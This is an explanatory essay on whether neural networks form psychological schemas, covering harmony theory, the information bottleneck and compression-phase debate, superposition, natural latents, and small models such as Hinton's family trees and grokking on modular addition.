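# Do Neural Networks Form Schemas? Compression and Relational Structure in Learned Representations

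## What a schema is and how to tell whether a network has one

In psychology, a schema is a general pattern of knowledge that leaves out detail, specifies roles and their relations, and can be filled in with the particulars of a new case. The usual example is a restaurant visit. People who know the schema expect a customer, a waiter, a menu, a meal and a bill, and they expect the customer to sit down, order, eat and pay, in that order. The schema leaves out the colour of the tablecloth and the name of the waiter, which change from one restaurant to the next. It also includes how to act. Bein (2025) notes that a person who receives a menu knows to read it and place an order. Bein also treats schemas as modules that people can recombine, so the schema for an airport can contain the one for a restaurant.

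A schema is useful mainly for inference. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson built a program, the Script Applier Mechanism, that used such patterns of events, which they called scripts. In an example from *The Schema Spectrum*, by Samiei, Precup and Richards, a news story describes a man ordering food, and the program could infer that he probably paid even if the story never mentioned it.

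Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current language models, learn from examples, and no programmer gives them a restaurant schema. Psychologists and computer scientists were already debating in the 1980s whether networks form one anyway. A clear answer requires deciding what would count as a schema in a system made of numbers.

### Schemas in psychology

Samiei and colleagues trace the term to the Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who used it for the frameworks children use to organise their experiences. Piaget described two ways a schema and an experience can come to fit each other. In assimilation, the child interprets the experience to fit the schema, as when a child calls every furry four-legged animal a dog. In accommodation, the child changes the schema to fit the experience, and learns that the animals that meow are cats. In experiments by Tse and colleagues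 that McClelland discusses, rats learned new associations faster when these agreed with what they already knew.

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett found something like assimilation in memory. In work he published in 1932, he had people of European background read an indigenous North American story and later retell it. The men in the story go out to hunt seals, but many readers remembered them fishing or sailing. A sample recall on DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* page opens with two men who "went fishing". Bartlett concluded that people partly reconstruct what they remember. These errors are more informative than correct recall would be, because fading alone could remove the seals from a memory, but replacing them with fish takes some general pattern of what men do at a river.

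In 1980 the cognitive psychologist David Rumelhart gave the idea more internal structure. In his version, a schema has slots, or roles, and fillers are the particulars that occupy them. A schema for houses has slots for the number of bedrooms, the neighbourhood and the type of heating, and understanding a new house means filling them in. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, from the same decade, concerns the relations between the slots. She argued that an analogy carries over the relations between things but not what they look like, and that people who compare many analogous cases gradually build schemas that consist of the shared relations.

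In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested whether people can use such relations. They used an old puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. People who had first read a story about a military problem with the same kind of solution tended to find the analogous answer if they were given a hint to use the story. A textbook chapter, *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, gives success rates of 10 percent for people who saw only the puzzle, 30 percent for those who had read the story, and 75 to 92 percent after the hint.

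Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, predicted that people who induce a general schema from concrete cases would transfer it more easily. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that readers of two analogous stories did transfer the solution significantly more often than readers of one, both before the hint and in total. Many readers had the relevant knowledge in memory and could apply it, but did so only after the hint. Neural networks can show the same gap between having information and using it.

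### What happens inside a network

A neural network is made of connected units. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function to get its own activation. The units are arranged in layers. The input enters at the first layer, each later layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives the output. The list of activations that an input produces at a layer is that layer's representation of the input. Since a list of numbers is a vector, researchers can treat representations as points in a space and measure the distance between them.

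Training sets the weights. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from random weights, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and makes all the changes together. It repeats the last three steps, often millions of times. In a network with several layers, the backpropagation algorithm calculates the changes. Several researchers discovered it independently, and Thomas and McClelland (2007), in *Connectionist models of cognition*, credit a 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams with demonstrating its usefulness.

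As Smolensky observed in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, training does not specify what values the hidden units, those between input and output, should take. Only the output has a target, so researchers must find out afterwards what the hidden units have come to represent.

Current language models are transformers, networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At each position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Some of these additions come from attention heads, which move information from one position to another. A head at one word computes how relevant each earlier word is and combines information from those words, weighted by relevance. In "Maria paid the waiter because she was in a hurry", a head at "she" might bring in information from "Maria". Other components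 then process each position separately.

Researchers examine such a network mainly with two tools, linear probes and causal interventions. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on the network's activations, that compares a weighted sum of them with a cut-off. If the probe correctly identifies whether Maria or the waiter paid in sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. Researchers can go further with a causal intervention, in which they change an internal activation while the network is running and check whether the output changes as predicted.

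### Four tests

The definition of a schema gives four tests for a representation. The first is whether the representation discards irrelevant detail, as a schema does. Two accounts of a restaurant visit should lie close together if they differ only in the tablecloth, but not if they differ in who paid. Saving space by discarding information is called lossy compression. Which details are irrelevant depends on the task, so a network that has to predict the decor should keep the tablecloth.

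The representation should also separate roles from fillers, the particular people or things in those roles. "Maria paid Tom" and "Tom paid Maria" involve the same people and the same action, so a list of these elements could not distinguish the two sentences. A network separates roles from fillers if it encodes the role of payer in the same way whoever pays.

The pattern also has to work with new fillers, such as an invented name or a dish that never appeared in that role during training. Gick and Holyoak's readers faced a similar test when they had to apply a story about soldiers attacking a fortress to a problem about treating a tumour with rays.

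Finally, the representation has to cause the behaviour. If a researcher changes the part that seems to encode the payer from Maria to Tom, the network should then treat Tom as the one with less money.

A network can pass any one of these tests and fail the rest. A classifier that sorts texts into "restaurant" and "other" discards nearly everything, including who paid whom. A network may encode payer and payee cleanly for the hundred names in its training data but fail on a new name. It may also answer correctly about new names only because the payer came first in every sentence, in which case it has learned about word order and nothing about paying. Intervening on the stored trace of a single memorised sentence will change the output, which shows that the network uses the trace but not that the trace is general. A probe can also find information that the network never uses, much as Gick and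 Holyoak's readers remembered the story without applying it. A good case for a schema therefore needs all four results for the same representation.

### Explicit structure or emergent pattern

Most theorists who tried to define schemas precisely treated them as objects in memory. Marvin Minsky argued in 1975 that the ingredients of existing theories were too minute and unstructured to account for common sense. He proposed frames, which are data structures with labelled slots, each with a default value. Schank and Abelson's scripts apply the same idea to sequences of events.

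In *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks*, Jakovác and Telcs (2026) define a schema as S = (I, O, P, Φ), where I is the set of input slots, each with a type that limits what may fill it, O is the set of output slots, P is the set of prerequisites, and Φ is the mapping that determines which outputs become available once suitable objects fill the inputs. For example, their successor schema has an ordering as a prerequisite and picks out b as the successor of a if b comes after a with nothing in between. The definition separates roles from fillers, so a new object can fill a slot if it has the right type. Jakovác and Telcs caution against equating what a language model has absorbed with an explicit structure like this. They cite experiments in which models matched only some identifiers to their labels in public catalogues of concepts, and did better on concepts that are frequent on the Web. Those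 experiments tested memory for individual facts, so they bear only indirectly on roles and relations.

People easily handle situations that their stored schemas do not cover. In *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1986) gives the example of a diner who gets a headache in a good restaurant and, without effort, asks the waitress for an aspirin. The restaurant script does not include headaches, and the headache script involves going to the medicine cabinet at home. Smolensky therefore proposed that memory contains many small fragments, which he called knowledge atoms, rather than scripts. These atoms combine to form whatever script the situation requires. He named the account harmony theory, after the quantity that determines which atoms become active together.

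Harmony measures how well a state of the network agrees with itself. The network describes a situation by a list r of features, each +1 (present) or −1 (absent). Each atom i has a list kᵢ of the values that it specifies, with 0 for the features on which it is silent. The harmony of a state is

H = Σᵢ sᵢ aᵢ [ (r · kᵢ)/|kᵢ| − κ ]

where aᵢ is 1 if the atom is active and 0 if not, sᵢ is the atom's strength, and |kᵢ| is the number of features it specifies. The product r · kᵢ counts agreements minus disagreements. The constant κ, between −1 and 1, sets how strict a match must be. Suppose an atom specifies four features and the situation agrees on three. The fraction is then (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. With κ at 0 the atom adds to the harmony and tends to switch on; with κ at 0.6 it would subtract 0.1 and tends to stay off.

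Given some features, the network fills in the others. It treats the probability of a completed state as proportional to e^(H/T), where H is the state's harmony and T is the computational temperature. Lowering T makes the most harmonious state more dominant, and as T falls towards zero the network settles into that state, which is the best completion. Smolensky could then define the older terms statistically. When a child reads about presents, party hats and a cake with candles, the default filler of a slot in the birthday-party schema is the slot's most probable value, and the permitted fillers are those with a probability above zero. The links between slots are correlations, and no compartment in memory corresponds to a slot.

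A companion chapter by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, shows the idea in a very small network. They asked two people to imagine an office, a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, sixteen times each, and to judge which of 40 descriptors applied ("sofa", "oven", "very small"). Each descriptor became a unit. Instead of training the network they calculated the weight between any two units directly from the 80 descriptions:

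w = ln [ P(both) · P(neither) / ( P(only the first) · P(only the second) ) ]

Descriptors that tend to occur together, like refrigerator and stove, are connected by a positive weight. Those that exclude each other get a negative weight, and independent ones get zero. No single unit represents "kitchen", and the network's knowledge of kitchens exists only in the tendency of certain units to activate one another. "Schemata are not things," they concluded. The network stores connection strengths, and the schema appears when an input activates the units.

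The example does not fully support the conclusion that Rumelhart and colleagues draw from it. The network cannot represent furniture outside its 40 descriptors, and its weights record which things occur together but not how they are related. They suggested that a more realistic model would represent televisions with a group of units, where the group is the slot and its particular pattern is the filler, but they only sketched this idea. Smolensky restricted the 1986 theory to static situations, so it does not cover a restaurant visit, which unfolds over time. He noted that such events would require an extension.

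Samiei and colleagues want to revive harmony theory because language models seem to absorb, distort or resist new information much as people do, even though nobody designed them to have schemas. They identify a model's schemas with the activation patterns that correspond to high-probability sequences of words. They treat schemas as a descriptive tool for scientists, and use the word for the abstract end of a spectrum that begins with detailed memories of single events. They also concede that any memory in a distributed network would behave as schemas do. But if detailed memories speed up learning just as schemas do, then how easily a model learns a new restaurant story cannot show whether it has abstracted anything from the old ones.

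The two accounts call for different evidence. If a schema is an explicit structure, some component of the network should store it. The network should use the same units or attention heads for every restaurant, and damaging them should remove its knowledge of restaurants but leave other knowledge intact. A thorough search that finds no such component is evidence against the schema. If a schema is a description of probable patterns, a failed search is not evidence against it. Researchers should instead test how the network completes partial inputs, including which defaults it supplies and whether an unusual filler in one role changes the default in another.

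Smolensky compared schemas with classical physics, which approximates quantum physics in some conditions and breaks down in others. On this view, slots and fillers should describe a network well in ordinary cases and badly in odd ones, but each odd case is a problem for someone who defends explicit slots. The emergent account is therefore harder to refute. It can also become too easy to satisfy, because any trained network has some activation patterns that are more probable than others. The tests for separate roles and new fillers guard against this. A network can also pass them partially, as Rumelhart and colleagues expected. In their account, the more tightly a group of units is connected, the more it behaves like a conventional schema, so a network might have a good schema of restaurants and a poor one of weddings.

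## Why learning to predict should discard information

A schema for restaurant visits leaves out the colour of the tablecloth. Information theory, the mathematics of coding that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives a reason to expect that any system that learns to predict will also leave out such details. Storing a detail uses capacity, which is wasted if the detail doesn't help the system predict. This argument holds for an ideal learner with limited capacity. Researchers have disagreed about whether ordinary training makes real networks behave this way.

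### Rate, distortion and the bottleneck

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The entropy H(X) of a variable X is the average number of bits needed to identify its value. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average number still needed by someone who knows Z. The mutual information I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) is how much knowing Z reduces that number.

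Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes the best possible lossy compression. It looks for the encoding that minimises

R + λD = I(X;X̂) + λ E[d(X,X̂)]

Here X is the original and X̂ is the compressed version. The rate R is the number of bits that X̂ keeps about X. The function d measures how badly X̂ stands in for X, and the distortion D is the average of d over all inputs, written with E. The number λ sets the weight on distortion, so a larger λ favours faithful copies over short codes.

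Somebody has to choose d, and the choice decides which details count. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that an arbitrary distortion function amounts to an arbitrary selection of features. They proposed to name a second variable Y that the compressed version should help predict. For a speech recording, Y could be the transcript if the task is to recognise words, or the speaker's identity if the task is to recognise voices. The information bottleneck then minimises

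I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

where Z is the representation of X, I(X;Z) is what it keeps about the input, and I(Z;Y) is what it can tell about the target. The number β is the value of a bit of prediction, measured in bits of storage. At β = 0 the best representation maps every input to a single point, and as β grows it becomes more detailed.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoding:

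p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp( −β D_KL[ p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ] )

The left side is the probability that input x receives code z. The term D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the forecast of Y based on the code differs from the forecast based on the input, and it is zero when the two agree. Inputs that give the same forecast therefore have the same probability of receiving each code, however different they look. This gives a precise definition of irrelevant detail as any difference between inputs that doesn't change the forecast.

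### Eight animals

Take eight equally likely animals: a robin, an owl, an ostrich, a penguin, a bat, a moth, a dog and a trout. Three yes/no questions identify any one of them, since 2³ = 8, so a code that keeps them all distinct has I(X;Z) = 3 bits. Now suppose the task is only to predict whether the animal has feathers. Four do and four don't, so the answer carries 1 bit, and a code with one value for each group predicts it perfectly. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, give a formula for codes that sort items into groups:

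I(X;C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |C_c| log₂|C_c|

where |X| is the number of items and |C_c| the size of group c. Two groups of four give 3 − (4·2 + 4·2)/8 = 1 bit.

The bottleneck quantity is 3 − β for the full code, 1 − β for the feather code, and 0 for the empty code, which treats all eight animals alike. The feather code is better than the full code at every β, because the full code's other 2 bits do not improve prediction. It is better than the empty code only if β is above 1, when a bit of prediction counts for more than a bit of storage.

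A summary made for one task helps with another only to the extent that both depend on the same distinctions. The feather code is no help if someone later asks whether the animal can fly, because two feathered animals (the robin and the owl) and two featherless ones (the bat and the moth) can. A code that kept both properties would have needed 2 bits from the start. The feather code helps somewhat if the question is whether the animal lays eggs. All four feathered animals do, and so do the moth and the trout, but the bat and the dog don't. The code therefore determines the answer for half the animals and leaves even odds for the rest, which means it provides about 0.31 of the 0.81 bits in the answer.

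A language model has to predict the rest of the text, which is a much richer target than a single feature such as feathers. Later sentences in a restaurant story often depend on who paid, so a good summary of the story so far keeps that detail. They seldom depend on the colour of the tablecloth, but a model that has discarded the colour will predict the text poorly if a guest spills wine on the cloth and the narrator describes the stain.

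### Short codes and lossy summaries

People also call language models compressors in a different sense, because a good predictor yields a short lossless code for its data. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, show how this works with arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. In their example, the letter A has probability 0.45 and takes the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The letter I then has probability 0.6 and takes 60% of that stretch, from 0.09 to 0.36. At the end of the text, the coder writes down a binary number that picks out the remaining interval. Texts that the model predicts well leave wider intervals, which need fewer digits. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover every letter.

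Encoding a symbol with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a word takes 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits if the model gave it 1/1,024. Language models train by minimising the average of this quantity, so training a model to predict text better is the same as training it to encode text in fewer bits.

Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of its original size. It also compressed image patches to 48.0 percent and speech to 21.0 percent according to the main results table, though the abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4 percent. By either set of figures, it compressed images more than PNG (58.5 percent) and speech more than FLAC (30.3 percent), the formats specialised for those data. These percentages exclude the size of the model. Its 70 billion parameters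 take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so including them would bring the compressed gigabyte to about 14,000 percent of its original size.

This code is lossless, so a short code cannot show that the network has abstracted anything. Any loss would have to be in the network's internal representation. If a model's activations no longer contain the colour of a tablecloth when the story mentions it again, the model gives the right word a low probability. The coder then needs extra bits for that word, but the decoder still recovers the text exactly. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the use of a finished model as a lossless compressor from the idea that training is itself lossy compression.

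To predict well, a network's activations must keep enough of the relevant information, but they need not drop the rest. The usual training objective rewards prediction, as the bottleneck objective does, but it lacks the bottleneck's penalty on I(X;Z), the information the activations keep about the input. If networks do discard irrelevant detail, something else has to cause it.

### The dispute over a compression phase

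Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, argued that the hidden layers of a deep network must compress the input to generalise. They based this conclusion on bounds on the error of learners with limited data. Each layer receives its input only from the layer before, so later layers cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer loses. They proposed placing each layer on an "information plane", whose axes are the information the layer keeps about the input and the information it has about the label.

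Two years later, in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks from 50 random starting points on an artificial task. The task had 4,096 possible inputs, each made of 12 binary digits, and a yes/no label. To estimate mutual information, they divided the range of each unit's activation, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded which inputs fell into which bins. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands of further passes.

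Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss of information to noise in training, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. Early on, most batches changed the weights in similar directions. After about 350 passes through the data, the error was small and the differences between batches dominated, so the weights drifted almost at random among settings that kept the error low. They argued that this drift erases information that isn't needed to predict the labels, and believed it largely explained why deep networks generalise. However, when they used only 5 percent of the inputs for training, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

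In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues traced the second phase to the choice of nonlinearity, the function that each unit applies to its summed input. The 2017 networks used the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, the sums grow too, and more activations fall into the outermost bins. Different inputs then share a bin, so the estimate falls. Many modern networks instead use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit, and Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase with it. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) summarises their conclusions that networks can generalise without compression and that fitting and compression happen in parallel.

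The argument then turned to measurement. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) reports that a reply to the critique by Saxe and colleagues claimed they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and that they responded with further experiments using other estimators. In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues raised a more basic problem. A network without noise is a fixed function, so if its units can take any value in a continuous range, two different inputs will almost always produce slightly different activations. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the exact I(X;Z) would then stay at 12 bits throughout training, because the activations identify the input. A measured fall therefore depends on how the activations are binned, and means only that some of them have moved close together. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*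 (2019) also describes the measurement as ill-defined in deterministic networks.

Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the units, which gives the quantity a definite value. They attributed the falls they observed to clustering, in which inputs of the same class moved towards one another. They also questioned the link between compression and generalisation, and Conklin and colleagues cite their work for the finding that generalisation does not necessarily require compression.

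Later results are mixed. Lorenzen and colleagues studied quantised networks, whose activations take a limited set of values, so they could calculate the information exactly instead of estimating it. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* reports that they saw compression consistently only in the output layer. But *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* does report compression, and Conklin and colleagues report expansion followed by compression in the training of language models. The original claim, that training in general has a separate compression phase and that generalisation depends on it, has not held up. The clustering is better supported, and it matters more for schemas, which require inputs that differ only in irrelevant detail to lie close together, even if a tiny trace of that detail remains.

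### Superposition

A network short of space can also keep more features and accept some errors, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues called superposition in 2022. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a waiter, that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. A layer with N units can have only N directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others, an effect called interference.

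Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, set out the small model that Elhage and colleagues used. A list of features f passes through a layer x with fewer units, and the model tries to rebuild the list:

x = Wf,  f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared difference between f and f′, weighted by each feature's importance.

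Two features and one unit are enough to show the trade-off. Let W be (1, −1) and b be zero, so that the unit's activation is the first feature minus the second. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, the activation is 0.8 and the model rebuilds both values exactly, since ReLU changes the second output from −0.8 to 0. If the features are 0.8 and 0.5, the activation is 0.3, and the model wrongly returns 0.3 and 0. The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is active one time in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active one time in ten thousand. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of such models, and these bounds are tight when features are very rare.

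Bereska and colleagues treat superposition as compression beyond the lossless limit. To measure it in a network whose features are unknown, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as combinations of a few elements from a large dictionary. They calculate each element's share pᵢ of the total activation, then use these shares to calculate an effective number of features, F = e^H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the shares using natural logarithms. Dividing F by the number of units N gives the degree of superposition, ψ = F/N. Two equally active features on one unit give ψ = 2, and any value above 1 means interference. In small models where they could measure superposition directly from the weights, the two measures correlated at 0.94. The absolute counts depend on the autoencoder's size and settings, so only comparisons that keep these the same are reliable.

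This kind of packing worked less well for some tasks. When Bereska and colleagues compressed networks that reverse or sort short sequences, ψ rose to about 1, and further compression made performance collapse. They suggest that the features in such tasks are active on too many inputs for collisions to stay rare. A narrow layer therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has discarded detail, since rare details are the ones it can pack with the fewest collisions.

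### When different learners should agree

Two learners could describe the same world in unrelated ways if their summaries depend on the task and on chance differences in training. AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have given conditions under which the two descriptions should be related. They consider latent variables, which a learner infers instead of observing. They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires that the observed parts of the world give no further information about one another once the latent is known. The second, redundancy, requires that the learner can still recover the latent after losing any one part.

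Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads nine times in ten, and two people each toss it a thousand times. The type of coin is a natural latent, to a very close approximation, because one person's tosses don't help predict the other's once the type is known, and either set of tosses is enough to identify the type with near certainty.

Suppose Alice's latent A satisfies mediation, so the two sets of tosses are independent given A, and Bob's latent B satisfies redundancy, so he can read B from either set. If B could still vary once A was known, one set would carry information about the other, which contradicts their independence. B is therefore a function of A. If both latents satisfy both conditions, A is also a function of B, and the two learners have the same summary up to relabeling. With only two tosses in each set, redundancy fails and the argument does not apply.

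The main claim of the wider research programme is that many kinds of learner converge on the same abstractions. In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the programme's theorems, which then had an earlier form, did not establish this claim and that few experiments supported it. The later results on natural latents allow for small violations of the conditions, which brings the results closer to real data. They still assume that both learners make the same predictions about what they observe and that each has a suitable latent, and they do not show that gradient descent finds one.

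The conditions also fit some parts of a schema better than others. The setting of a restaurant story is redundant because a reader can infer it from the menu, the waiter or the bill. But the story may mention who paid in only one sentence, and a reader who misses that sentence cannot infer it from the rest.

### Amount and organisation

Mutual information stays the same if one relabels the values of a variable, as long as different values keep different labels. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby relied on this property when they treated two layers as equivalent if they carry the same information, even if their units encode entirely different features. They recognised that the measure then ignores how complicated a function is, and proposed adding a little noise to make it depend on the distances between inputs. But distance alone does not distinguish a payer from a payee. *Toward a Unified Mathematics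 of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) compares ten mathematical frameworks for concepts and rates information theory as naturally suited to abstraction but not to composition, the building of complex concepts from simpler ones.

Payments among a hundred people have 9,900 possible ordered pairs of payer and payee, and identifying one takes about 13.3 bits if all are equally likely. A network could represent the payer in one group of units and the payee in another, or it could give each pair an arbitrary serial number. Both codes keep the same 13.3 bits and discard the same irrelevant details, so the information bottleneck formula gives them the same score. But when a new person joins, the network with separate groups of units can represent them as either payer or payee, while the network with serial numbers has no code for any payment that involves them.

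## Small networks trained on kinship, arithmetic and sequence patterns

It is hard to tell which kind of code a network has learned from ordinary text, because nobody has a full list of the text's regularities. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a structure themselves, such as a family tree or a rule of arithmetic, and generating examples from it. They then train a small network on some of the examples and check whether it has recovered the structure.

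The check needs a strict standard, because with enough freedom one can match the states of almost any system to the steps of almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also require the match to hold under interventions. Their example is a circuit that compares two pairs of binary digits. One part computes whether the first two digits match, another does the same for the last two, and the output is whether these two parts agree. A neural network can implement each part with two hidden units. For digits x₁ and x₂, the units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are equal exactly when the digits match.

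Suppose the input is 0, 0, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "disagree". A researcher can run the network on 0, 0, 1, 1, copy the activations of the two units for the second pair, and paste them into the run on the original input. In the circuit, this swap would change the output to "agree". If every such swap has the same effect in the network as in the circuit, the network implements the circuit. Researchers call the swap an interchange intervention, a precise form of the causal test.

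### Hinton's family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on data with a known structure, the family trees of two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. The trees are identical except for the names. Colin is the son of Victoria and James in one, and Alfonso is the son of Lucia and Marco in the other. Twelve relations, such as father, wife and niece, gave 104 cases. In each case the network received a person and a relation, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to activate the output unit for every person who fit, which in this example meant the units for Colin's two aunts.

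Each person had one input unit, so the input did not encode that Colin resembles his sister Charlotte more than his grandfather. The 24 person units fed a layer of six units, and the 12 relation units fed another six. Two more layers, of 12 and 6 units, led to the 24 outputs. Hinton trained the network on 100 cases, going through them 1,500 times, and kept four others for testing.

He then looked at the weights into the six person units to see which people activated each one. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same representation as the Italian in the same place in the tree. Another unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The training cases contain no labels for generation or branch, but the network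 learned to encode both because they help predict the answers.

None of the six units encoded the person's sex. Hinton explained that sex was redundant because each of the twelve relations already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is a woman whether the question is about Colin or Charlotte. He expected that a relation such as "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode sex. Sex was irrelevant here by the information bottleneck's definition, so the family-tree network is a good example of selective compression.

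Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights. It answered all four test cases correctly in one run and three of the four in the other. Eight answers are a very small sample, but simple association could not have produced the correct ones. In training, the person in each test case had appeared only with other answers, so direct correlations would have favored those. The network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, which suggests that it used the same knowledge for both family trees.

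The evidence on roles is weaker, because Hinton built them into the design. One group of units represents the person in the question and another represents the person in the answer, so nothing in the network marks Colin in a question and Colin in an answer as the same person. Hinton suggested that a network could solve this by translating each role-specific code into a single standard code for the person, but this network had no such mechanism.

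Hinton argued that a network that had learned enough about a newcomer called Jane to place her in the oldest generation would predict that her husband was old too, but he tested only new questions about people already in the training data. He also did not report removing a unit to see which answers changed, so the evidence for what the generation and branch units do is their weights and the plausibility of the interpretation.

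### Rooms as stable states

The room network that Rumelhart and colleagues built in the same year shows something that the family trees don't, which is how a network can supply defaults. They fixed "ceiling" and one other descriptor on, then let the remaining units change one at a time, always in the direction that raised the total

G = Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ + Σ eᵢ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and eᵢ is the outside input to unit i. G plays the same part as Smolensky's harmony. It is high when units with positive weights between them are on together, and the network stops changing when no single change would raise it further.

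Rumelhart and colleagues' network had forty on/off units, each representing a room descriptor, which gave it about a trillion possible states. Whichever single descriptor they fixed on, the network ended in one of five states, corresponding to a typical kitchen, office, bathroom, bedroom and living room. When they fixed "oven" on, the units for coffee cup, sink and refrigerator turned on, followed by the unit for a small room, and then those for toaster and coffeepot.

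The five size descriptors inhibit one another, so normally only one stays on, and together they act as a slot with a default filler. The default is very small for the bathroom, medium for the bedroom and very large for the living room. The default also depends on what else is in the room. When Rumelhart and colleagues fixed both "bed" and "sofa" on, the network settled on a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. Windows and drapes formed a smaller pattern inside the larger ones. The typical office had neither, but G was higher with both than with only one.

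Fixing a descriptor changes the others as predicted, so the stored weights pass the causal test. However, the weights did not come from training, and Rumelhart and colleagues slightly adjusted the data to bring out some of their points. People did most of the abstraction before the network existed, when they reduced each imagined room to yes/no answers. The model therefore shows that a network can hold schemas as stable states, but not that training would produce them. Apart from room size, little in it resembles a role, and its fixed descriptors rule out new fillers.

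### From memorised sums to a circular code

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3 because the count starts again after 12. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on such tasks often answer every training example correctly long before they can answer new ones. Accuracy on new examples stays low and then rises sharply, a pattern they called grokking.

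Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They used a clock with 113 numbers, which has 12,769 possible sums, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of them. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 percent, but accuracy on the other sums approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

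The network had placed the numbers around a circle and turned addition into rotation. The twelve-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is the position of 3. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

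cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For 240 and 210 degrees, the first gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbors on the circle, 2 and 4, still score 0.87.

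The network separates neighbours better by using several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds. If the numbers advance 150 degrees per hour on a second circle, 2 and 4 score −0.87 there, while 3 again scores 1. Adding the two circles' scores gives 3 a total of 2 and its neighbours a total of 0. The next-highest total is 1, shared by the numbers 1 and 5. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five such speeds, or frequencies.

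Interventions support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output significantly increased the error, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70 percent. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the sum, the network did worse than random guessing.

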